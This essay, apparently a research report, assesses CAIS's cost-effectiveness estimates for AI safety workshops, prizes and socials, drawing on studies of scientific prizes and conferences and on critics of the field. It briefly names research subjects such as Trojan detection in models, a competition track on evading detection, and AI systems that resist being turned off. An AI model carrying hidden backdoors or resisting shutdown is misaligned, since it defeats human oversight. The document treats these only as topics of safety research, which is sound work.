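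Two later events give a rough idea of how much the size of a prize matters. The Center for AI Safety's year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), reports that more than 125 teams entered the 2023 Trojan competition and made over 3,400 submissions. The 2022 competition had a larger prize pool but only 70 submitting teams. On the other hand, *AISN #45* (2024) reports, without mentioning any prizes, that a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents accepted 34 of 51 submissions. The 2022 workshop had accepted more than 100.

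These comparisons suggest opposite conclusions, and neither isolates the effect of the money. The 2023 competition had a more popular subject than its predecessor, while the 2024 workshop had a narrower subject and took place at a conference with more safety events. An organiser could get better evidence by offering different prizes for similar workshops in the same year.

### Where the estimated shift came from

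The estimate depends most on the 0.07 rise in relevance, which came from guesses. The Center for AI Safety asked people with experience of running such events what participants would study with and without the events, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and says most of its assumptions came second-hand, after "a short moment of thought".

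When a reader asked how CAIS had calculated the workshop's figure, it replied that it had estimated that 107 different teams submitted papers. It thought that nearly two thirds of the papers would have been at least as relevant as robustness research even without the workshop: about 3 percent on subjects with a relevance of 100, 30 percent on subjects with a relevance of 10, and another 30 percent on subjects as relevant as robustness. CAIS put the average relevance at 3.41, but these percentages imply an average above 6, so its explanation presumably leaves out a step.

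The people CAIS consulted then estimated how many papers the workshop would produce and how likely each was to be additional. The last column of this table gives the product of the numbers.

| Relevance of paper | Expected number | Chance it is additional | Relevance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |
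| Total | 6.3 | | 9.45 |

The gain averages about 0.09 per team across 107 teams, within CAIS's reported range of 0.05 to 0.1. More than half of the gain comes from the top row, a one in twenty chance of a single paper on a subject like power aversion. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the total gain would fall by more than 40 percent, and no one could tell from the workshop's papers which chance was right.

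The table also estimates about 2.1 additional papers, which would put the cost of the $100,000 in prizes at about $48,000 per additional paper. That is higher than the earlier rough figures of $12,500 to $25,000 per additional winning paper, which covered only the best-paper awards. It is unclear whether the people CAIS consulted meant papers written for the workshop or papers its authors would write later. If they meant the workshop alone, CAIS has treated a couple of extra papers as a lasting change in the authors' research.

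The reader who had asked for the calculation accepted that CAIS could use a model to turn the organisers' intuitions into decisions, but saw little use in it for people who had no reason to share those intuitions. The objection is fair because CAIS refers to one "main practitioner" on workshops, so much of the estimate may depend on one person's impressions of an event they had helped to run.

CAIS tested how its results change with the assumed shift in relevance. In the model, a guaranteed move from a subject with no relevance to one with a relevance of 10 has the same value as a 1 percent chance of moving to one with a relevance of 1,000. People can reasonably disagree about both the chance and the relevance, and CAIS found that two plausible views could give results more than a thousand times apart. The workshop's advantage over paying a scientist is only 19-fold, and it would disappear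 if the real rise in relevance were about 0.004.

The test changed the odds in the same way for every event, so it did not change the order of the three events. CAIS had also told the reader that the order did not depend heavily on the shifts, because the shifts it assumed differed only by a factor of about two, while costs per person differed by a factor of about 20 and the average weight of participants by a factor of about seven. The reader answered that the order could still change if one kind of event persuaded far more people than another, and saw no obvious reason to expect the shifts to be so similar. This objection stands because the factor of two is itself one of the guesses.

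CAIS assumed that engineers who entered the Trojan competition would not shift their research at all afterwards, and it was more confident of this than of its other assumptions. The prize helped to attract the newcomers on the Exness team, but under this assumption people like them add almost nothing to the competition's 26 QARYs. The assumption looks roughly right for the team so far, since none of its members seems to have made Trojans a lasting subject of research. The model leaves out the value of their winning method to people who already studied Trojans.

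Other assumptions matter less. CAIS varied labour costs, team size, hours spent per entry, the share of senior people, and the gap between scientists and other types of researcher. It changed most of these by a factor of about 1.8, and the last by about 3.2. The results for the workshop and the competition were fairly stable on a logarithmic scale, where even a doubling looks small.

### The ML Safety Social

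The event with by far the best score, the ML Safety Social, offered no prizes. It was a loosely organised gathering at NeurIPS 2022, in the New Orleans Convention Center. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited people working on or interested in AI safety to meet possible collaborators. It suggested using the conference's app to arrange one-to-one meetings, and offered topics such as how to interpret models and what AI policy should be.

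CAIS estimated that spending $5,200 on the social event produced 150 QARYs. A commenter ran the code and got an average of about 310 attendees, which implies that each attendee added about half a QARY. The commenter found this surprising for a social event and asked whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there.

Half a QARY is less than it sounds. In the code, the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists, and the relevance of that person's research rises from 0.206 to 0.257. Counting that rise over the equivalent of about four years gives half a QARY. The commenter's doubt still applies to the rise, which is about 25 percent from one evening of conversation.

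The commenter thought the code assumed that about 100 people would each gain a little. The formula more probably means that CAIS expected 0.2 of a person to move to a subject with a relevance of 100, and another 0.2 to one with a relevance of 3, which matches how it calculated the workshop's figure. If so, nearly all the benefit of the social depends on a one in five chance that one of the hundreds of people there starts working on a subject like power aversion. That is believable for a large gathering but very hard to check. The commenter also noticed that CAIS had divided the gain by 400 people while expecting only about 310, which suggests a small mistake.

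CAIS counted attendees generously, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The event was so cheap that small changes in its costs matter a lot. About half of the $5,200 went on fixed costs, and in some of CAIS's tests, higher labour costs left no money for attendees.

The starting figure of 0.206 for the social is far below the 3.41 for the workshop's authors, so CAIS believed that most people at the social worked on subjects with little connection to safety. By CAIS's own guesses, then, free conversation at the social reached more outsiders than $100,000 in paper prizes did. But the people at the social had chosen to attend an event about safety, and some may have been about to change subject anyway.

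CAIS recommended running several kinds of event if there was enough money, and did not conclude that funders should stop paying for workshops and prizes. Spending more on a social soon stops bringing in more people, but workshops and competitions can use larger sums. The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't justify the size of the workshop's prizes, since a funder could also pay for more workshops with smaller prizes.

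### How long the effect lasts

CAIS justified the 20 percent discount by arguing that research subjects often grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence on what comes later. It suggested that if research on the inner workings of neural networks had started a year earlier, the subject might now have 20 percent more researchers. It considered even a 30 percent discount plausible, which would reduce the workshop's total to about 225 QARYs. CAIS also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most valuable safety research will need more advanced AI systems to study. If so, later work should count for more, and courses for students would look better compared with workshops.

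The discount hardly affects the order of the three events, because all of them influence research from the start. How long the influence lasts matters more. In its worked example, CAIS compares participants' research before and after the event, which assumes that their mix of subjects would otherwise have stayed the same. But safety research was growing quickly anyway, so some participants who moved towards it would probably have done so a year or two later without the workshop.

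With a 20 percent annual discount, the first year accounts for a fifth of the value of a permanent effect, and the first two years account for 36 percent. If the workshop only brought changes forward by one year, its benefit would be about 70 QARYs, or 650 per $1 million, which is still better than paying a scientist directly. The last $75,000 in prizes would produce about 290 QARYs per $1 million, which is not much better than paying a scientist directly.

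### CAIS's defence and the missing follow-up

CAIS published the model to "support — not determine" decisions, and said that a programme with a low score could still be worth running. It argued that writing the assumptions down lets people see exactly where they disagree. The objections above support this, since readers could trace them to particular lines of the published code. CAIS also listed things the model leaves out, such as how one programme affects another. The QARY covers only research, so it excludes any influence on policy. The lowest relevance CAIS uses is zero, so the model can't assign a negative value to research that makes AI more dangerous, although the X-Risk Sheet prompts authors to consider whether their work does so.

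To improve on the guesses, CAIS recommended comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of a control group. If r is the average relevance of a group's research, the estimate would be

effect = (r after − r before, for participants) − (r after − r before, for the control group)

The control group would show how far researchers were moving towards safety anyway. Authors from other NeurIPS workshops that year might serve if they had similar experience and interests. Authors who chose a safety workshop may already have been more likely to move towards safety, so the researcher would also need to match the two groups on their earlier publications.

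The effect that CAIS assumed would be hard to detect even with a careful study. If one of 570 participants moved from robustness to a subject with a relevance of 100 for reasons unrelated to the workshop, the group's average would rise by about 0.17, more than twice the assumed effect of the whole workshop. It would be better to count how many people changed subject and ask them why. Such a study could detect or rule out a large effect, such as 5 percent of the authors taking up safety research.

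No one appears to have published such a comparison for the workshop, the competition or the social. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has continued to hold similar events. It reported that about 300 researchers came to each of two socials in 2023, at ICML and NeurIPS, and estimated that over 200 attended its 2024 socials at ICML and ICLR. It also opened SafeBench, a competition with two and a half times the workshop's prize money. A reader had asked whether the model had changed what CAIS funded. These choices don't settle the question, because CAIS kept the cheap events that did well in the model but also ran a much larger prize competition with another funder's money.

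CAIS did ask what difference some of its other work in 2023 had made. It surveyed the laboratories that used its free computing cluster, and 70 percent of those that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. Answers like these can be too favourable, because users want the service to continue. Even so, CAIS could easily have asked the workshop's authors whether they would have written their papers without the prizes.

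The closest thing to a later evaluation is *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the relevant team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which covers far more than conferences. The author writes that the team's surveys and many conversations suggest past efforts to bring people into the field had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. The finding is little evidence about the hundreds who attended a workshop or entered a competition and then returned to their previous work.

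## Studies of prizes and conference travel in other sciences

Economists have measured how researchers in other fields respond to prizes, grants and meetings, though nobody tracked the authors from the 2022 workshop. After work on a subject wins a major scientific prize, the subject attracts about 37 percent more new researchers than similar subjects do. However, persuading established scientists to change subjects is very expensive, and the size of a prize seems to matter less than its prestige.

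### Major prizes and new entrants

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest study and covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They range from the Turing and Wolf prizes to hundreds of less famous ones with Wikipedia entries. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave 11,539 topics.

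Jin and colleagues matched each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had won no prize. The matches had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. If Y is one of these measures for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ is the average for its matches, the gap t years after the prize is

Δₜ = log Yₜ − log Ỹₜ

and e^Δ − 1 gives the gap as a percentage. For new entrants, the gap after ten years was 0.313, or 37 percent.

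| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Researchers who stay with the topic | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Highly cited scientists from the discipline | 47% more |

An entrant is anyone publishing on the topic for the first time, so an experienced robustness researcher writing a first paper on Trojans would count. About 46 percent of the entrants were "rookies" who had never published before on any topic.

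Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Matching topics on their past growth can't rule out that a committee saw a breakthrough and gave a prize to a topic that was about to grow quickly anyway. A similar comparison for the 2022 safety prizes would have the same problem, since ChatGPT came out a few days before the workshop and its effect might look like an effect of the prizes. In Jin and colleagues' study, about four in ten prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

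After adjusting for other features of the prizes, Jin and colleagues found that prize money was associated with only 1.9 percent more citation growth, compared with 5.3 percent for prizes limited to one discipline. The recency of the winner's work mattered most, as topics grew faster when the winner had taken them up shortly before the prize. A workshop award has both of these features, since it goes to very new work in a single discipline.

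But the extra researchers in the study received no prize money. They presumably heard about a well-known prize and came because it made the topic look important or good for a career. Most people who hear about a workshop award were at the workshop or know the winners. An award for one short paper also gives outsiders much less information about a subject than a major prize for years of work, so its effect on new entrants is probably far below 37 percent.

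Research on best-paper awards at computing conferences is closer to the workshop case, but it measures citations, not whether researchers changed subject. The Community Data Science Collective's *Awards and citations at computing conferences* summarises a study by Wainer and colleagues, in which a best paper had a 72 to 78 percent chance of getting more citations than a paper without the award. These figures don't show whether the award attracted readers or the judges picked good papers.

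A prize can lead the winner to leave the subject. Jin and colleagues mention earlier research in which prizewinners tended to move to new topics, and *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) notes a similar result for Nobel laureates. A $5,000 award to a doctoral student is unlikely to have this effect, because it brings little of the freedom that a Nobel Prize does.

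### Prizes announced in advance

Good evidence on inducement prizes is scarce. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review for policymakers, finds only a "very small evidence base".

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is one of the few studies to estimate the counterfactual effect of prizes. It examines the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. The society usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward and how much it would pay. Its engineers then tested the entries, often on working farms. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards.

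Brunt and colleagues compared how many people entered each category as the prizes changed from year to year:

- Doubling the total prize money brought 7 percent more entrants.
- Each additional medal brought 12 percent more.
- Doubling the number of cash prizes, with the same average value, brought 23 percent more.
- Making the prizes larger, without adding more of them, brought slightly fewer.

The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one of the winner's machines. Inventors mainly wanted the society's approval, which they could use in advertisements. A student benefits similarly from listing a best-paper award on a CV.

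These figures allow a rough check of the CAIS model, in which raising the workshop's prize money from $25,000 to $100,000 increased the benefit by 44 percent, entirely by attracting more people. At the society's rate, those two doublings would attract about 14 percent more entrants. If CAIS had instead used the extra money to offer four times as many prizes of the same size, the society's figures would imply about 50 percent more. Results from Victorian plough-makers are weak evidence about machine learning students, but if they apply at all, a funder should offer more prizes before it offers larger ones.

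Brunt and colleagues also looked at patents, because more entries do not necessarily mean more inventions. Their best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines every three years. The society set this schedule in advance, so the prizes could not simply have followed inventors' existing interests. An additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in its category, and with 18 percent more patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a £50 renewal fee. The 18 percent estimate is sensitive to whether the analysis also includes cash prizes. Doubling the cash added less than 1 percent to patents. Over the whole century, neither cash nor medals had a statistically significant effect on patents, so the evidence that prizes led to new inventions is weaker than the evidence that they attracted new entrants.

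Brunt and colleagues then checked whether the prizes had only drawn inventors away from other machines. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 changed category, but they were not significantly more likely to do so when there was a prize to win. This suited the society, which wanted more inventions overall, but it is less encouraging for a safety funder that wants Tomas to give up image compression. The estimates are imprecise, and all the categories were farm machinery. The test also followed people who were already inventing, so it can't show how many took up inventing because of a prize.

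A safety funder could copy the rotation by announcing the subjects of its workshop prizes for the next three years. Researchers would have time to start new work, and the funder could compare the number of papers on each subject in years with and without a prize. The society eventually gave up strict rotation because the fixed order kept it from responding to new developments, which would be a much bigger drawback in AI.

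In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Grand Challenge, a race for self-driving vehicles with a $1 million prize. DARPA (2014) describes it as a way to get beyond the organisations that usually did defence research. Fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course, but none finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, went about seven miles. The prize went unclaimed, but the US Department of Defense told Congress that many people considered the race a success because of the interest it created. DARPA attracted that interest without paying the prize, whereas the funder of a workshop's best-paper prize pays even if it prompted no new work, because a workshop always has a best paper.

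Prizes can also fail to attract the best work. According to *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose. Workshop authors, by contrast, can win an award and still publish the paper at a main conference.

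### The price of changing subject

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, sometimes invites grant applications on a subject it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used scientists' responses to these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what they study.

To shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers calls a shift of that size "a qualitatively small difference".

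Scientists cared a lot about whether an invitation's subject was close to their previous work. In *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), invitations in the top 1 percent for similarity to a scientist's past research had an effect on the scientist's chance of applying about 100 times larger than invitations at the 80th percentile.

A $5,000 workshop prize is half a percent of $1 million and is paid only once, but the two amounts are not directly comparable. NIH grants pay for staff and equipment, while a prize is personal income. A medical researcher who changes subject may need new laboratory methods, whereas a machine learning researcher can often try a new problem with the same computers and some of the same code. Workshops also require much less than NIH does, since a short paper does not commit a researcher to a new programme. A prize of a few thousand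 dollars may therefore be enough to get a short paper from a researcher in a neighbouring field, but Myers's results make it unlikely that the money alone would keep that person working on AI safety.

The 37 percent rise in new entrants after major prizes does not necessarily contradict this, because almost half of those entrants were publishing for the first time and had no established subject to give up. Students choosing their first topic are probably much easier to influence than professors. If so, CAIS's estimate for the Trojan competition is too high, because CAIS treats the two groups as equally easy to influence.

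Myers's findings also suggest that a prize will draw the most people if its subject is close to their existing work. Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of CAIS, similarly told the research organisation Rethink Priorities that whether a subject was part of mainstream research had been a major factor in how many people took part in earlier CAIS prizes. This makes it hard for a safety funder to choose a subject. Robustness researchers can easily enter a robustness contest, but CAIS considers their work far less valuable than research on power aversion, which few people know how to study.

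Myers found that NIH's targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A large workshop prize might similarly attract stronger authors. To find out, the funder would have to compare all the submissions with those from a workshop with ordinary prizes.

### What people gain from attending

Since travel grants rarely prompt new papers, any effect on research has to come from the meeting itself. Researchers who attend conferences may be more sociable or ambitious than those who stay at home, so simply comparing the two groups can be misleading.

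In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual conference at the last minute. In *Lost in the storm*, Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017) studied how the cancellation affected the scholars due to attend, using the Midwest Political Science Association's conference as a comparison. These scholars published 548 joint papers, about 12 percent fewer than the 624 expected, according to the figures in Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*.

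The loss was greatest among scholars who worked far apart on closely related subjects. This makes sense because people in the same city can meet without a conference, and people with nothing in common are unlikely to write a paper together. A workshop on one subject brings together the kind of people who lost most from the cancellation. But it is much smaller and shorter than a national conference, so it would lead to far fewer extra papers. People with closely related interests are also mostly specialists already, so paying for them to meet may help them do more safety research but doesn't bring anyone new into the field.

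De Leon and McQuillin had also used the cancellation to study what happened to the papers scholars were due to present. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact* (2015) reports that presenting a paper at a conference makes other academics more likely to read it. A travel grant might therefore help spread an author's ideas, even if it doesn't change their own plans.

*Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) compared how collaboration changed among people who attended the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of specialised scientific meetings, and among people who did not. They used a statistical method designed to account for researchers choosing whether to attend. People who had never worked with anyone else at the conference became more likely to collaborate with other attendees, and existing collaborators became more likely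 to continue.

Junior researchers gained more than senior ones, which supports spending travel money on students. But people who already had ties to the conference also gained more, so a complete outsider may get less from the trip than a young specialist. Researchers based closer to the venue also benefited more, so a funder can't assume that the longest flights are the best value. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hurricane study, which concerned the distance between two scholars rather than how far they had to travel.

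*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* found that scientists who served together on NIH grant review panels cited each other more for up to ten years after meeting. The effect grew with the number of times they had met. Reviewers have to discuss applications with one another, whereas someone can attend a one-day workshop without speaking to anybody.

Organisers can make such conversations more likely. Scialog is a series of conferences run by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a foundation. Participants talk in groups that the organisers assign, and at the end they can form teams of two to four and write research proposals. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) found that the assigned conversations strongly influenced who formed teams. A typical conference produces 20 to 35 proposals, and five to eight of them receive funding.

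A safety funder could use this format to put machine learning researchers in groups with safety specialists and then pay for the best new projects. Unlike a best-paper award, the money would go to work that had not yet begun. Some teams would form only to get the money, so the funder would need to check whether they lasted. It could follow the example of RCSA, whose staff have regularly measured how well the format works as part of the programme since the first Scialog in 2010, according to RCSA (2025).

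Most of this research is about people who met in person. The 2022 workshop was online, so its participants may have gained less from each other. The ML Safety Social was in person and almost entirely conversation, so CAIS's high score for it is somewhat easier to believe. But joint papers and citations are not the same as moving into AI safety, which is what CAIS was trying to estimate.

### When prizes work and when they fail

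Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily check the result, and when publicity makes winning worth more than the cash. If the likely winner is obvious, the funder can give that person a grant instead.

The Trojan Detection Challenge met the first two conditions well. Few funders would have thought to give three employees of a trading company a grant for Trojan research, and a server could score their method against everyone else's. The paper prizes met these conditions less well. Several of the known winners came from established safety groups that a funder could have found without a contest, and judges had to decide for themselves which papers were best. For this reason, Delaney thinks regular best-paper prizes may not be a good use of experts' time.

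When judges use their own opinions, entrants have an incentive to write what they think the judges want to hear, which was an obvious risk with the x-risk analyses. With precise criteria, people may instead improve the score without doing what the funder wanted, as in the Trojan competition's evasive track. Rethink Priorities adds that a poorly defined prize for AI alignment could damage the field's reputation, and that researchers may stay away if winning seems to depend on a few insiders' approval.

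A prize can attract publicity without being huge. Rethink Priorities considered a prize of up to $1 billion for solving important problems in alignment, but doubted that it would attract many more submissions than one of $100 million. This guess was based on only about 16 hours of research, and no one has offered a prize on that scale, but it agrees with the farm machinery results, where the value of a prize mattered less than the honour of winning it.

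Prizes also leave entrants to pay for the work themselves. Hanson, in *Prizes versus Grants*, quotes a newspaper's account of how grants replaced many of the prizes common in the 1700s, partly because scientists came to need expensive equipment and staff before they could discover anything. Paying upfront is less of an obstacle for workshop prizes, because a researcher can write a short paper on an ordinary university computer, but it would rule out many people if the research required training a large model. Delaney suggests combining prizes with some upfront funding, which the Trojan competition did on a very small scale with its $100 computing credits.

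Entrants who win nothing do most of the work in a prize competition. In the Trojan competition, 63 of the 70 teams that submitted entries won none of the main prizes. Some of them probably duplicated each other's work, since competing teams have a reason to keep useful methods secret. Authors who miss out on a best-paper award are better off because they still have a paper, but for the same reason, many of them would have written it without the prize.

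A funder can get more from a prize by paying part of it later. Williams describes a $30 million prize that American electricity companies offered in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. It sold too few, and the companies never paid the prize. A safety funder could similarly pay half of a workshop prize at once and the rest if the winner published another safety paper within two years. This would give someone like Tomas a reason to stay, though Ines would collect the second half for work she was going to do anyway.

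## What recipients and critics said

Prize money can also change how outsiders see a field, an effect none of those studies measured. In late 2022, Timnit Gebru, who studies the harm that existing AI systems do, criticized the safety prizes because she thought donors were using their money to steer research. Some researchers who wanted AI safety to succeed were also critical at the time, because they feared that large prizes would put off established scientists.

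### Gebru's criticism of the workshop

Gebru wrote about the NeurIPS workshop in Wired in November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt. She cited the $100,000 in prizes and the FTX sponsorship as evidence that money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was steering AI research. The workshop was not held until 9 December, so she was criticising the offer, not the choice of winners.

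Only half of the $100,000 was for best-paper awards, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, or about $5,000 for each of the ten papers. That is still more than three times what the AI for Math Workshop pays for a best paper, so the awards were large by ordinary standards, though less so than the $100,000 total suggests.

The other half, for x-risk analyses, supports Gebru's case, because judges of a normal best-paper award don't ask authors to discuss any particular idea. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* required entrants to engage with existing arguments, which a sceptic could perhaps have done by rejecting them. But an author who concluded that their work had nothing to do with existential risk would have had trouble winning.

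Safety funders have also paid for criticism of their own views. That autumn, Beckstead announced the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, which offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. An essay arguing that the fund was badly wrong could have won. The workshop could likewise have stated that critical analyses were eligible.

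It is unclear whether FTX paid for the workshop's prizes, but it did fund the organiser, CAIS. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to the company's court motion. That is more than four times Open Philanthropy's grant to CAIS for its 2022 events. Gebru's argument depends little on which funder paid for the prizes, since both wanted more research on the dangers of advanced AI.

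It is unclear whether the prizes steered research, since an author could collect the x-risk money without changing the work, and CAIS's own advisers expected only about two additional papers. The funder wanted the prizes to change what people studied, and Gebru objected to them for that same reason. If the prizes mostly went to people who would have written the same papers anyway, they were a poor use of the funder's money and did little of the harm that Gebru feared.

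One reader sympathetic to effective altruism replied that Gebru was right about the harm from existing AI but wrong about the movement. The reader took Gebru to be saying that AI investors had co-opted safety research for their own financial gain. The reader called this an error and suggested that the best way to disprove it was to work on the problems she had raised, including AI's energy use, propaganda, the exploitation of data labelers, unemployment, and the concentration of power in the companies that deploy AI. The reader would not even have minded if companies had withdrawn language models from public use and kept them for research.

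That concedes a good deal, but it does not undermine the criticism of the prizes, because a donor who sincerely fears human extinction can steer research as effectively as one who wants to protect an investment. One way to test the charge is to ask whether a paper on one of the problems in the reader's list could have won. A paper on AI-generated propaganda might have fitted under systemic safety, but one on the treatment of data workers would have had no obvious place among the workshop's four subjects.

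### Prizes as a way of building a community

The most detailed academic criticism of the prizes treats them as part of a larger system. Shazeda Ahmed carried out the research with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, her colleagues at a technology policy centre at Princeton University, and they published it in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In its summary of a talk by Ahmed, Princeton CITP lists the four practices that the researchers say sustain this community:

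- online forums and career advice;
- forecasts about the future of AI;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the community's forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers on how to make them safer. The student eventually notices that the same community has shaped most of these decisions. It has also shaped how companies, universities and politicians think about AI. At almost any point in that story, a prize competition could give the student a first problem to work on or a first line on a CV.

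Ahmed and colleagues' study is descriptive. They examined each of the four practices, traced where the community's main ideas came from, and looked at where its money went, including the Future Fund's grants. This is a good way to show that prizes, forums and papers involve many of the same people and ideas, but it can't show how much difference the prizes made, because that would require some idea of how the community would have developed without them. They also chose not to study parallel communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Computer security and many other subjects have their own prizes, forums and career advice, so it is hard to tell from this study whether AI safety is unusual.

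Some evidence from the prizes fits their account well, such as the overlap between the winners at the 2022 workshop and the SafeBench winners. The three Exness employees fit it less well, since none is known to have joined the community after winning.

Nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal of the study. One reader on a forum popular with the community complained that the introduction was hard to read and never reached its main point. Academics have mostly used the study as a starting point for their own proposals.

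Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, cite it as evidence that people in the field usually mean catastrophes from future systems when they talk about AI safety. They think the field would do better with a broader definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Research on biased algorithms or invasions of privacy would then count in the same way as research on power-seeking machines. They also quote the 2021 agenda from which the workshop took its four subjects, where Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" (long-tail risks are rare but very severe).

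Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect who collaborates with whom, how researchers judge each other's work, and which experts politicians consult. These boundaries matter more once funders and conferences write them into their rules, as CAIS did by reserving half of the prize money for discussions of existential risk.

A safety funder could accept the broad definition and still pay only for research on existential risk, on the grounds that it had compared the possible harms and judged extinction the worst and most neglected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, and this funder would claim to have done so. The disagreement would then be about how likely extinction is and how much prizes can reduce that risk, which no definition of AI safety can settle.

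The broad definition would not fully satisfy Gebru either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify a lot of work on power and legitimacy as outside AI safety, because that work asks who should make decisions and not only how to prevent harm. Part of Gebru's complaint is that a few rich donors have so much influence over research, and adding a prize for papers on bias would not change that influence.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Ahmed and colleagues with a rich description of the community but notes that they don't set standards for the quality of its research. Navaie proposes eight standards, with a scoring guide that funders and conferences could use. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result.

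Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and a sample that small could contain none even if the true rate were 28 percent. The study also has no comparison group from other areas of machine learning, where independent checks may be just as rare. But if a community judges its own work without outside checks, its prizes could reward the papers its members already find convincing. None of the 2022 prizes was specifically for replicating or refuting someone else's result. A funder worried about this criticism could offer such a prize, and replication might also suit newcomers, who would not have to invent a new problem.

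Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes a closed community. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, avoiding academia's problems but perhaps losing some of its strengths. From that point of view, the NeurIPS workshop was an improvement, because it brought the subject to a mainstream conference and required papers to go through review.

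Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* uses Ahmed and colleagues' account to explain what drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. It also traces the fear of machines dominating humans to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The idea is therefore much older than the safety funders, though they may have helped spread it.

### Objections to company money

Critics say similar things about companies. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a journal's special issue on AI and the concentration of power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press interview with several contributors to the issue, quotes the argument that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science. If so, a workshop without any philanthropic money would still not have been neutral.

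Workshop sponsorship is probably one of the weaker ways for a company to influence research. Sponsors of awards at the AI for Math Workshop and AI4Science may have hoped for recruits or customers, but neither sponsorship required authors to write about a particular topic. Companies have much more influence as employers and as owners of the computers, data and models that many researchers need.

The x-risk prizes, by contrast, were tiny compared with what companies spend on AI research, but authors could only get them by writing on the funder's subject. The rule was at least public, so anyone who read one of the analyses could find out that its author might have been paid for it. Readers have no similar way to find out that a researcher has avoided criticising a likely employer.

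McAllister's advice to refuse sponsors who want a say in choosing the winner would help with both prize money and sponsorship, but it is hard to follow when the organiser and the funder share aims. CAIS designed the prizes, wrote the guide to x-risk analysis and ran the workshop, so a funder who agreed with CAIS had no need to interfere.

### A warning from inside the field

The sharpest exchange about how prizes look to outsiders concerned a contest unconnected to any conference. In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems: goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, and making sure that a powerful system lets people turn it off. Someone who had read the contest rules said the money came from Open Philanthropy.

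The organisers' "main target audience" was people who had never done alignment research. Entrants needed no experience, and their proposals could be no longer than 500 words. The organisers hoped to find promising researchers, raise awareness of the two problems and make some progress on them. They also thought the contest would be a good way for people to "think like an alignment researcher". This makes it a clear example of what Ahmed and colleagues describe, a prize that passes on a community's way of thinking, although university courses do much the same for their students.

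A commenter whom the organisers address as Jan liked the contest but thought its four judges would look very odd to machine learning researchers. After a quick look at the judges' publication records, Jan found one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, by Lauro Langosco, an early-stage doctoral student. Jan feared outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

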